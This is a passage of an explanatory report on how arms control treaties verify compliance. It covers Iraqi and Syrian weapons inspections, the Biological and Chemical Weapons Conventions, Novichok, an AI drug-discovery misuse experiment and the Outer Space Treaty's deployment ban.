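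Inspectors needed four years to prove that Iraq had made biological weapons. Iraq first denied having any programme, then admitted to a little military research that it called defensive. Its main production plant, al-Hakam, was in the desert, and Iraqi officials said it made animal feed. Inspectors visited the plant repeatedly but could not disprove this.

The breakthrough came from trade records. By early 1995 the inspectors had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and Iraqi officials could not account for about 17 tonnes of the imports. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. It did not admit filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law,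 who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Inspectors supervised the destruction of al-Hakam in 1996.

The inspectors established Iraq's purpose by comparing the amount of growth medium it had imported with the reason it gave for importing it, which is how the general purpose criterion is supposed to work. The missing medium was strong evidence because Iraq had imported so much. A country running a programme a hundredth of the size could have hidden its purchases among those of ordinary hospitals.

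The inspectors had less success proving that the weapons were gone. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991 and kept few records, so nobody could check the amounts. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no biological weapons. No undefeated country has accepted inspections like these, and a permanent treaty could not depend on them.

### Yearly declarations

The parties' yearly reports, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, are the only regular source of information under the treaty. Governments report on their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant laws and unusual outbreaks of disease. Form F is for a summary of any offensive or defensive research and development since 1946.

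Form F requires a government to decide which of its past projects were offensive, and so to draw the line between permitted and prohibited work. The Soviet Union's reports in the late 1980s described only a defensive programme. Russia filed a Form F in 1992 that acknowledged offensive work, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it a "débâcle" and say that Russia has never given an adequate account of the Soviet programme. As noted earlier, the United States omitted three secret defensive projects from its reports.

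By 9 December 2025, 117 governments, about three in five of the treaty's parties, had reported that year. The number set a record for the sixth year in a row, according to Guthrie (2025), who covers the treaty's meetings in Geneva for a network of non-governmental organisations. Governments still disagree about whether reporting is voluntary or a political obligation. Bhutan's delegate argued that small states fail to report mainly because they lack staff and money.

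No international body checks the reports. They can show that a laboratory exists and give other governments something to ask about, but a government that runs a secret programme can omit it from its report. Honest governments therefore bear most of the burden of reporting. Delegates in Geneva generally accept that the reports can encourage compliance but cannot be used to judge it.

### The attempt to add inspections

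In September 1991, after the Gulf War and the first Soviet visits, the parties asked a group of government experts to examine whether compliance with the treaty could be verified. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite images, audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff. It found that no single measure could reliably separate permitted from prohibited work, but that some, particularly in combination, would help.

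Inspectors at a nuclear or chemical plant can compare the amount of material entering with the amount leaving. Guthrie explains that with living germs, the two amounts may differ even at an honest laboratory. The inspectors in Iraq partly avoided this problem by counting growth medium instead, but they needed sales records from other countries to do it.

The parties then set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. In the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. The protocol would have worked in three main ways:

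- Governments would have had to declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and certain work with listed germs.
- A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of the declared sites, and held further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. The host would have decided how much the visitors could see.
- A government that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility.

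The protocol would have required governments to describe the sites where the boundary between research and development was most likely to matter, then let outsiders ask whether the equipment and staff matched the description. It would not have defined the boundary itself.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the text and that no amendment could repair it. The first American objection was that visits could give false assurance. A government that wanted weapons could keep its secret site off the list, or give visitors a convincing tour, and then cite the visit as evidence of innocence. The United States also feared that visitors would learn about weaknesses in its defences against germ weapons, and that competitors would obtain valuable secrets from drug and biotechnology companies. The companies remembered the Russian teams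 that had toured Pfizer plants in 1994.

Supporters replied that the protocol would be useful even if it missed some hidden laboratories, because a cheat would have to lie in more detail and investigators could check each lie. They also pointed out that the host could protect secrets by covering equipment and restricting access, and that British and other officials had tested this in practice visits without exposing sensitive information. The chemical industry had also accepted inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

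The history of Biopreparat gives each side some support. Under a protocol, Soviet leaders would have had to declare dozens of large plants or hide them, and hiding a plant with thousands of staff is risky. CISSM's slides conclude that a state could cheat successfully for 18 years because the treaty had no verification, and criticise the United States for ending the attempt to add it. But the experts who visited in 1991 could not make their hosts confess, even with information from Pasechnik. Protocol visitors on a short, managed tour would usually have known much less. The American objection is hard to answer for a small programme in one laboratory.

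Any change to the visits that eased one of the two American objections would have made the other worse. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, American officials believed that the least monitoring that could work was more than the United States could safely allow. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed the secret defensive projects, and some critics suspected another motive, because the protocol would have made such work harder to conceal. There is no proof that this motive was decisive.

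Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group worked by consensus, so it had to stop. In December 2001 American diplomats tried to formally end the group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year. Governments did not put verification back on their formal agenda until 2022.

### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

The purpose test also lets one government accuse another of breaking the treaty over work that may be lawful. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was paying for weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. The US Defense Department had funded some of these laboratories since 2005, under a programme that was set up to secure Soviet weapons and later helped countries detect disease and store germs safely. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

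Russia's case relied heavily on the undisputed facts that the laboratories held dangerous germs and that a foreign military had paid for some of the work. Both are consistent with protecting public health. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that could release insects, but a patent does not show that anybody built the device or what they would have used it for.

The treaty has two procedures for such disputes. Article V provides for consultation between the parties, who held a formal meeting under it in September 2022 at Russia's request. The United States and Ukraine answered the accusations, but Russia said it was not satisfied. Russia then became the first party to use Article VI, which allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, and proposed that the Council's members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain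 and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

The Soviet Union had made similar charges for decades, including a claim that the Americans had used germ weapons in the Korean War. Soviet documents from 1953 show that officials knew the Korean evidence was fraudulent. Russia's charge about the laboratories in Ukraine had no better support, but the treaty had no trusted inspectorate to test it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* uses the case to argue for better ways to check such claims. Inspectors could at least have compared the laboratories' stocks and records with their stated work, though they might not have persuaded Russia, which wanted to justify its war.

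### The working group and the AI proposal

In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has not tried to negotiate inspections itself. Its draft report proposes another body, which would meet about 20 days a year to discuss compliance and verification. The treaty's small staff estimated in 2025 that this would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the treaty's budget.

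The delegates have argued about what the new body may consider. Some insist that verification is worthless unless it is legally binding, while the United States has questioned references to legally binding measures. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in February 2026 American diplomats proposed limiting the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. Many other delegates wanted a wider scope, and some hoped to include the treaty's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology.

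President Trump had seemed to reverse American policy on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) thought that AI would not solve the verification problem but urged diplomats to use the political opening.

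Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government published no plan. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep governments' trust in it. When the working group met in August 2026, the only new working paper at the opening was an Iranian one about attacks on laboratories.

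An AI program that compares scientific papers, trade records and declarations might detect something like Iraq's missing growth medium sooner than human analysts. It would still depend on the data governments supply, and a suspicious pattern would not show what a laboratory was for. Guthrie also asks whether states would trust a shared system whose reasoning they could not follow, or would risk training it on secret intelligence.

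By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). All of it remained provisional until they accepted the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised the most persistent objections, and an Italian ambassador warned that the process could collapse if the next session failed. That session, the last on the group's schedule, opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no means of verifying compliance. If delegates agree on the report, a review conference in 2027 can set up the new body, which would then begin discussing what inspectors might check.

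## The chemical weapons ban: purpose, listed chemicals and quantity limits

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent body of inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention took effect in 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. Members have also destroyed 74 former weapons plants and converted 23 to peaceful work.

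The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, but routine inspections concentrate on chemicals on one of three lists and on plants that handle more than a set quantity.

### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. As in the biological treaty, research is not among the banned activities, and the text does not define "develop".

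Article II applies the biological treaty's general purpose criterion to toxic chemicals and their ingredients. They count as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity suited to it. A waterworks can therefore lawfully keep chlorine to treat water, but the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into a bomb. A chemical is toxic under the treaty if its effect on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

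The treaty permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful work, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement. The first group includes research by name and ends with the words "other peaceful purposes", which implies that research qualifies only if it is peaceful. The treaty's only test for that is the type and quantity of the chemicals.

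Article III comes closer to distinguishing weapons laboratories from others. A state that joins must declare any site that it has used since 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons", including laboratories and test ranges. The state itself decides which of its institutes fit this description. The word "primarily" lets it leave out an institute where weapons work was secondary, and a government that regards all its work as defensive may declare none.

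### The three schedules

The lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how much risk they pose and how much industry needs them. UK government guidance (2016) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no lawful use. It includes sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth category covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could be converted to weapons production.

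| Category | A site must declare if it handles, in a year | Inspectors may visit routinely if it handles, in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except in the small laboratories described below | Any declared amount |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
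| Unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 the figures count what a plant produces, processes or consumes. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals they count production only.

Schedule 1 also has upper limits, which apply even to work with a lawful purpose. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the full text. A state may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and within these limits:

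- The whole state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.
- It may produce them at one "single small-scale facility". Each reaction vessel there may hold at most 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than five litres may hold at most 500 litres between them.
- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
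- Further facilities, each with government approval, may make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or drugs.
- Any laboratory may make less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or drugs without declaring it to the OPCW.

Unlike germs, chemicals don't multiply, so a state that wants a thousand times more nerve agent needs roughly a thousand times more ingredients and either much larger equipment or much more time. The rule on vessels also makes a sudden increase harder. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when it joined the treaty in 2013, so a one-tonne limit keeps a research stock far smaller than an army's arsenal. Proposals to limit AI by the size of a training run borrow this idea of a quantity limit.

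The quantity limits offer much less protection against a murderer or a small terrorist group. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of impure sarin. The annex also doesn't limit the number of small laboratories, so a state could have many, each making less than 100 g, as long as the total stayed below one tonne.

### Three laboratories

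Suppose a university makes 50 g a year of a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical related to drugs that doctors have given cancer patients since the 1940s. If the study is medical and needs 50 g, the work is legal. The university does not have to declare it to the OPCW, and no inspector will come. National officials might know about it, though. In Britain anyone who wants to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence, and officials contact about 350 organisations a year for information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Some other members' laws are less thorough. If the university bought the chemical abroad instead, both governments would normally have to notify the OPCW 30 days before the transfer.

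A defence laboratory that makes the same 50 g to test gas masks faces much stricter rules, because the 100 g exemption does not cover protective work. It may make the chemical only at the single small-scale facility or at the one facility with a 10 kg protective allowance. The government must send the OPCW a new facility's location and technical description 180 days before work begins, then report every year how much the facility made, by what methods and for what use. Inspectors check the figures on site and can install monitoring instruments. Doing the same work at an undeclared army laboratory would put the state in breach, even if the staff only wanted to test masks.

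The stricter rule makes sense because a defence laboratory has the staff and secrecy that a weapons programme would need. But the state decides how to classify its research, and so which rule applies. A study of an antidote could count as medical or protective, and a government that called it medical could leave up to 100 g a year out of its declarations. Since the OPCW would not see that classification, it would have no routine way to question it.

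In the third laboratory, chemists make 50 g of a new nerve agent that is on none of the lists. The work is legal if they want to learn how to detect the agent or treat its victims. If they want a weapon, both developing the agent and making it break the treaty. In either case the Schedule 1 limits don't apply, and 50 g is far below the 30 tonnes at which a plant must declare an unlisted chemical. Member states must tell the OPCW about their protective programmes each year, but a weapons team would be very unlikely to report its work for this. A colleague, a national licensing office or a foreign intelligence service might notice the weapons work, but a routine inspector almost certainly would not.

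### What happens in a routine inspection

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Several thousand sites qualify for inspection, so an ordinary plant may go many years without a visit. These figures exclude inspections of stockpiles and former weapons plants, of which the OPCW had carried out 3,518 by August 2025.

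An inspection at one of the unlisted-chemical plants runs roughly as follows:

1. The OPCW picks the plant, partly at random and partly to spread visits across countries.
2. It gives the government at least 120 hours' notice. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours.
3. A small team arrives, and officials check its equipment. Government escorts then stay with it. Under Indian law, for example, an enforcement officer must observe the inspection and help clear up ambiguities, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains.
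4. Plant managers give a briefing of up to three hours on the site, its products and its safety rules.
5. The inspectors tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They also look for any sign of Schedule 1 production.
6. They may ask for samples, though they do this mainly at Schedule 2 sites. Plant staff usually take the samples, and the inspectors analyse them on the spot.
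7. The visit ends within 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. At a Schedule 2 site it can last 96 hours.
8. The inspectors give the hosts their preliminary findings, then write a factual report, on which the government can comment.

This procedure partly eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspectors can set their analysis software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a company does not have to reveal everything in its tanks. But software that searches for known weapons may not flag a new one.

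This system does not cover university laboratories, or company research departments that work below the thresholds. Inspectors can detect a factory that has moved into weapons production, but only after the research is finished.

### The inspection that no state has requested

Under Article IX, a member that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

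The accused government gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land. It can then negotiate over the boundary of the site and the terms of entry, but must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect the site. The government may cover equipment, remove unrelated papers and restrict the inspectors to a random selection of rooms, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

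The OPCW has rehearsed these inspections, but no state has ever requested one. The reason can't be a lack of suspicion, since the United States has publicly accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of violating the treaty.

One common explanation is that a search that found nothing would give false assurance, which American officials also feared about visits under the biological protocol. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and so lose a source such as a spy or intercepted communications. Another explanation is political, because a request amounts to a public accusation. The accused can respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military laboratories, much as Russian negotiators did over germ weapons in the 1990s.

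Governments also have easier options than a challenge inspection. They can first ask each other for clarification under Article IX, or invite OPCW experts to their own territory to identify a poison, as Britain did after an attack in Salisbury in 2018. Some diplomats say the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating by itself. Nobody can test that claim, and the threat becomes less believable each year the procedure goes unused.

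The fear that an inspection will find nothing is justified for a small laboratory. Staff could remove a few grams of agent and the relevant notebooks during five days of warnings and negotiations. Removing every chemical trace would be harder, but a trace alone might be consistent with lawful research on protection against chemical weapons. An inspection would be much more likely to find evidence at a large production plant, but satellites and trade records are also most likely to reveal that kind of site without an inspection.

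### Novichok: an agent outside the lists

From the 1970s Soviet chemists developed a new group of nerve agents that became known as Novichok. According to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, its managers wanted agents that Western equipment would not detect and ingredients that would look like those of ordinary industrial products. He and a colleague revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the month negotiators in Geneva finished the treaty's text. Russian authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. The treaty's schedules did not include the agents.

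Article II covered Novichok agents even while they were unlisted, because its definition of a chemical weapon doesn't depend on the lists. Any member that kept them for use as weapons broke the treaty from the day it took effect in that country. But the one-tonne limit, yearly reports and inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to them without a listing.

Governments knew about this gap for a quarter of a century. In 2008 Mirzayanov published what he said were the agents' structures. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed, but noted that the treaty's definition would cover any such chemical. Officials had a reason to stay silent, because listing a chemical in a public schedule identifies it to terrorists as well as inspectors.

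In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok nerve agent, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed their finding. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain accused Russia of carrying out the attack and said that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichok within the previous decade. Russia denied this. In September 2017 it had finished destroying its declared stockpile of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which included no Novichok.

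In November 2019 the members amended the schedules for the first time. They added several Novichok agents, including whole families of related molecules, and another group of nerve agents that Russia had proposed adding. The change took effect in June 2020, and the OPCW (2020) told members that the existing declaration rules for Schedule 1 would apply to the new entries.

Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found an unlisted nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones. Negotiators can keep extending the list, but chemists can change a molecule much faster than 193 governments can agree on an amendment. The purpose test already covers new chemicals, but it gives routine inspectors nothing specific to look for.

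### Chemicals for the police

The fourth permitted purpose, "law enforcement including domestic riot control", lets police use tear gas, but Article I forbids armies to use the same chemicals as a method of warfare. The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and governments have disagreed about how much more.

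In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the fourth day Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building, then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol, and doctors outside did not know what they were treating. British scientists later found traces of two powerful drugs related to fentanyl on survivors' clothing and in a survivor's urine.

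A broad reading of the exemption would allow Russia to develop this aerosol because the police needed it. A narrow reading, which the International Committee of the Red Cross has favoured, would allow police to use only riot control agents against people, and the drugs used at the theatre did not qualify because their effects did not soon disappear. The treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals support neither reading completely. They exclude law enforcement from the permitted uses, so no police force could justify using sarin, but the theatre drugs were on none of the schedules.

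The disagreement mattered for research because a police programme could produce almost everything an army would want. Its chemists would look for a drug that acts within seconds, and its engineers would learn to spread it evenly through a building. In December 2021 the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision.

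Although the decision is about use, a state can no longer easily defend developing such an aerosol by saying it is for the police. States can still study the drugs for medicine or protection, and the decision does not cover other ways of giving them, such as darts. The decision is an agreed interpretation, and the states that voted against it may not consider themselves bound.

Members must declare their riot control agents but don't have to accept regular inspections of these stocks, as the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, reminded them in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025). His staff therefore cannot verify that tear gas stays with the police. OPCW experts have confirmed three times that samples collected near the front lines in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas. A CS grenade that is lawful in a police store would be unlawful on a battlefield, whatever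 its design.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared 27 production facilities and its stock of chemicals. Foreign ships took the chemicals away in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of the chemicals and all 27 facilities.

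OPCW inspectors soon doubted Syria's declaration. A special team took samples and compared them with what Syrian officials said about each site. In 2015 Reuters reported that inspectors had found traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had not declared any such work. Syrian officials amended the declaration many times, usually after the inspectors confronted them with evidence. At one facility that Syria said it had never used to make chemical weapons, the team concluded that somebody had produced nerve agents or filled weapons with them.

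The inspectors' method could show that the declaration was false, but not where the missing weapons were. That changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let the OPCW visit suspect sites, copy documents and interview former weapons scientists. Arias told members in November 2025 that the old government had deliberately left many important elements of its programme out of the declaration. He also said that it had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead the inspectors. "Unsuccessfully" understates the effect of the deception, which had kept weapons out of their hands for more than a decade.

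The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others might have played a part in the programme. The inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and thought at least four of them might belong in Syria's declaration. They had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding questions about it. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in northern coastal and central Syria, as well as thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

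Even when a government cooperates, inspectors can learn of evidence without being able to secure it. The OPCW (2026) reports that former experts of the Assad government told it about one undeclared site in August 2025, but that poor security delayed the visit into 2026. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the Syrian authorities had reported.

In July 2026 the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" and restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified that 42 of the undeclared bombs had been destroyed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

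In Syria, as with Biopreparat and Iraq, insiders supplied much of what outsiders had failed to find. This case is more troubling for the chemical treaty because inspectors had a legal mandate, good laboratories and twelve years. The hidden items also included finished munitions, which are far easier to recognise than research.

### Molecules designed on a computer

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for medicines, to speak at a conference about new technology and chemical weapons. The company's software proposed new molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those that seemed likely to be poisonous. For the conference, the researchers changed the scoring to favor poisonous molecules instead.

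In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment in which an AI model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity in under six hours. The molecules included VX and other known agents, although the model's training data contained no nerve agents. They also included new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than the known agents.

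Nobody made any of these molecules, so the predictions remain untested. A chemist also can't learn from a high score how to make a substance, whether it would keep in storage, or whether it would survive being sprayed. The experiment matters more for a government that wants an agent outside the schedules than for one that wants any working nerve agent, because several of those already exist. Soviet chemists spent years finding unscheduled agents in the laboratory, whereas software can produce thousands of candidates in an afternoon, though most may be useless.

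Article I can be read either way on whether such a design counts as development, but the stronger argument is that it does. The treaty bans development separately from production and possession, so the ban must cover some work done before the weapon exists, and a team that designs a molecule because an army wants to use it has started that work. A strict reader can still argue that a chemical weapon is a toxic chemical or a device, and that a file on a computer is neither. The test of type and quantity also cannot be applied when the quantity is zero.

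The OECD's definitions suggest a boundary between applied research, such as searching for molecules that might be toxic, and development, such as choosing one and working out how to produce, store and spread it. If the ban begins at development, a weapons team could lawfully complete the search, unless its purpose already made the search unlawful. The work by Urbina and his colleagues was permitted whether the test is the stage of the work or its purpose, since they wanted to warn people about the misuse of their own software.

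The rules for Schedule 1 forbid a state to "produce, acquire, retain, transfer or use" listed chemicals beyond the limits, but they don't forbid designing chemicals. A government could therefore run the software without declaring anything. It could then make a few grams of an unlisted result to test the prediction, and the schedules wouldn't require it to declare that either. In his 2025 statement, Arias called the growing ability to develop toxic chemicals outside any verification "a new factor of risk" and urged members to deal with it as a priority. Until they do, a case against the designers would have to rest on evidence of what they meant to do, such as their orders, funding and messages to one another.

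## The Outer Space Treaty: a line drawn at deployment

The Outer Space Treaty's main ban applies to an event, putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, so questions about what a weapons designer meant to do mostly don't arise. The treaty took effect on 10 October 1967, and 118 states belong to it.

A nuclear test had shown why such a ban might be useful. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and that the radiation it left made large parts of space dangerous for spacecraft for five years.

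### What Article IV covers

Article IV, as reproduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration, commits parties not to place in orbit around the Earth "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also may not install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, but governments usually take the term to include chemical and biological weapons. States may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, which is a stricter rule than the one for orbit.

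| Activity | In orbit around the Earth | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a nuclear weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Placing a conventional weapon | Not banned by Article IV | Banned, as a use that is not peaceful |
| Testing a conventional weapon | Not banned by Article IV | Banned |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not banned by Article IV | Banned |
| Scientific research by military personnel | Allowed | Allowed |

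A state may therefore design an orbital nuclear weapon, build it, test its parts on the ground and keep it in a warehouse. In November 1967 the State Department told American embassies that the treaty did not prohibit developing space weapons or deploying them at bases on the ground. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that a ballistic missile may also carry a nuclear warhead through space. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear test explosions in space.

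Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit, whatever their purpose. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the State Department concluded that these defences would violate the treaty, partly because nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon from an offensive one. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, American officials could justify a copy of a Soviet bomblet by citing their defensive intent.

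### Why negotiators chose deployment

Western governments proposed an inspection system for outer space in August 1957, but the Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch its first satellite, did not accept it (FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*). In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space, with verification through the United Nations.

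Under President Kennedy, a secret committee of diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers unanimously opposed any ban. Porteous explains that its members feared foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, and doubted that anyone could detect a small warhead once it was in orbit. Kennedy overruled them. In July 1962 he questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and asked what it could detect by itself.

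In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that his government had been wary of demands for inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not make any, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban. The two governments stated their intention in a UN resolution that October, and negotiators later used its wording in Article IV.

A ban on developing orbital weapons would have required inspectors in the rocket factories and launch centres that both governments most wanted to hide. Banning only their deployment required much less access, because each side could watch the other's launches from outside.

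The ban also required the superpowers to give up little. A paper from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, quotes Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric as saying that the United States had "no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit". A bomb in orbit is exposed to attack and harder to aim than a missile in a silo. The absence of any known nuclear weapon in orbit since 1967 is therefore weak evidence that a deployment ban can restrain a government that wants the weapon.

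### What outsiders can check

Article XII lets parties visit each other's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis. No state has built a base there. Under Article X a government can ask to observe another's launches, but the host has to agree. The treaty doesn't provide for inspecting a satellite before launch or in orbit. American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

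Verification therefore depends on national technical means, the methods a state uses to monitor another on its own. A Pentagon memorandum of February 1967, quoted in The Space Review, expressed "very high confidence" that the United States could detect a satellite launch, but warned that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already objected that the country could not verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. The Air Force planned an interceptor, Program 922, that could have approached satellites with detectors for nuclear material, but it never flew a mission.

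President Johnson's officials replied that one bomb in orbit would not change the strategic balance. A useful force would need many weapons and a large supporting operation, which the Soviet Union could hardly hide. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made a similar point in November 1967, saying that an attacker would have to hit roughly 40 American bomber bases. This was a good argument about weapons aimed at the ground, but it doesn't apply to an anti-satellite weapon, because a single explosion could disable many satellites.

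### The Soviet fractional orbit

Less than four weeks after the treaty took effect, McNamara announced at a press conference that the Soviet Union was probably developing a "fractional orbital bombardment system" (FOBS). The Pentagon's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) gives his description. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls on its target. The Soviet rocket would put its warhead into an orbit only about 160 kilometres up, below the view of some American radars, and could approach from the south. A small engine would slow the warhead and drop it out of orbit about three minutes before impact.

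By then American analysts had tracked 11 launches since September 1966 in which the Soviet Union tried to bring the payload down within one orbit, according to Time's *The Space Bomb*. They could not be sure what the tests were for. A government analyst concluded in a memorandum of 17 October 1967, filed with the transcript, that Soviet engineers were most likely practising how to bring spacecraft back from the Moon. McNamara thought the tests were more likely for a weapon but did not rule out a space programme.

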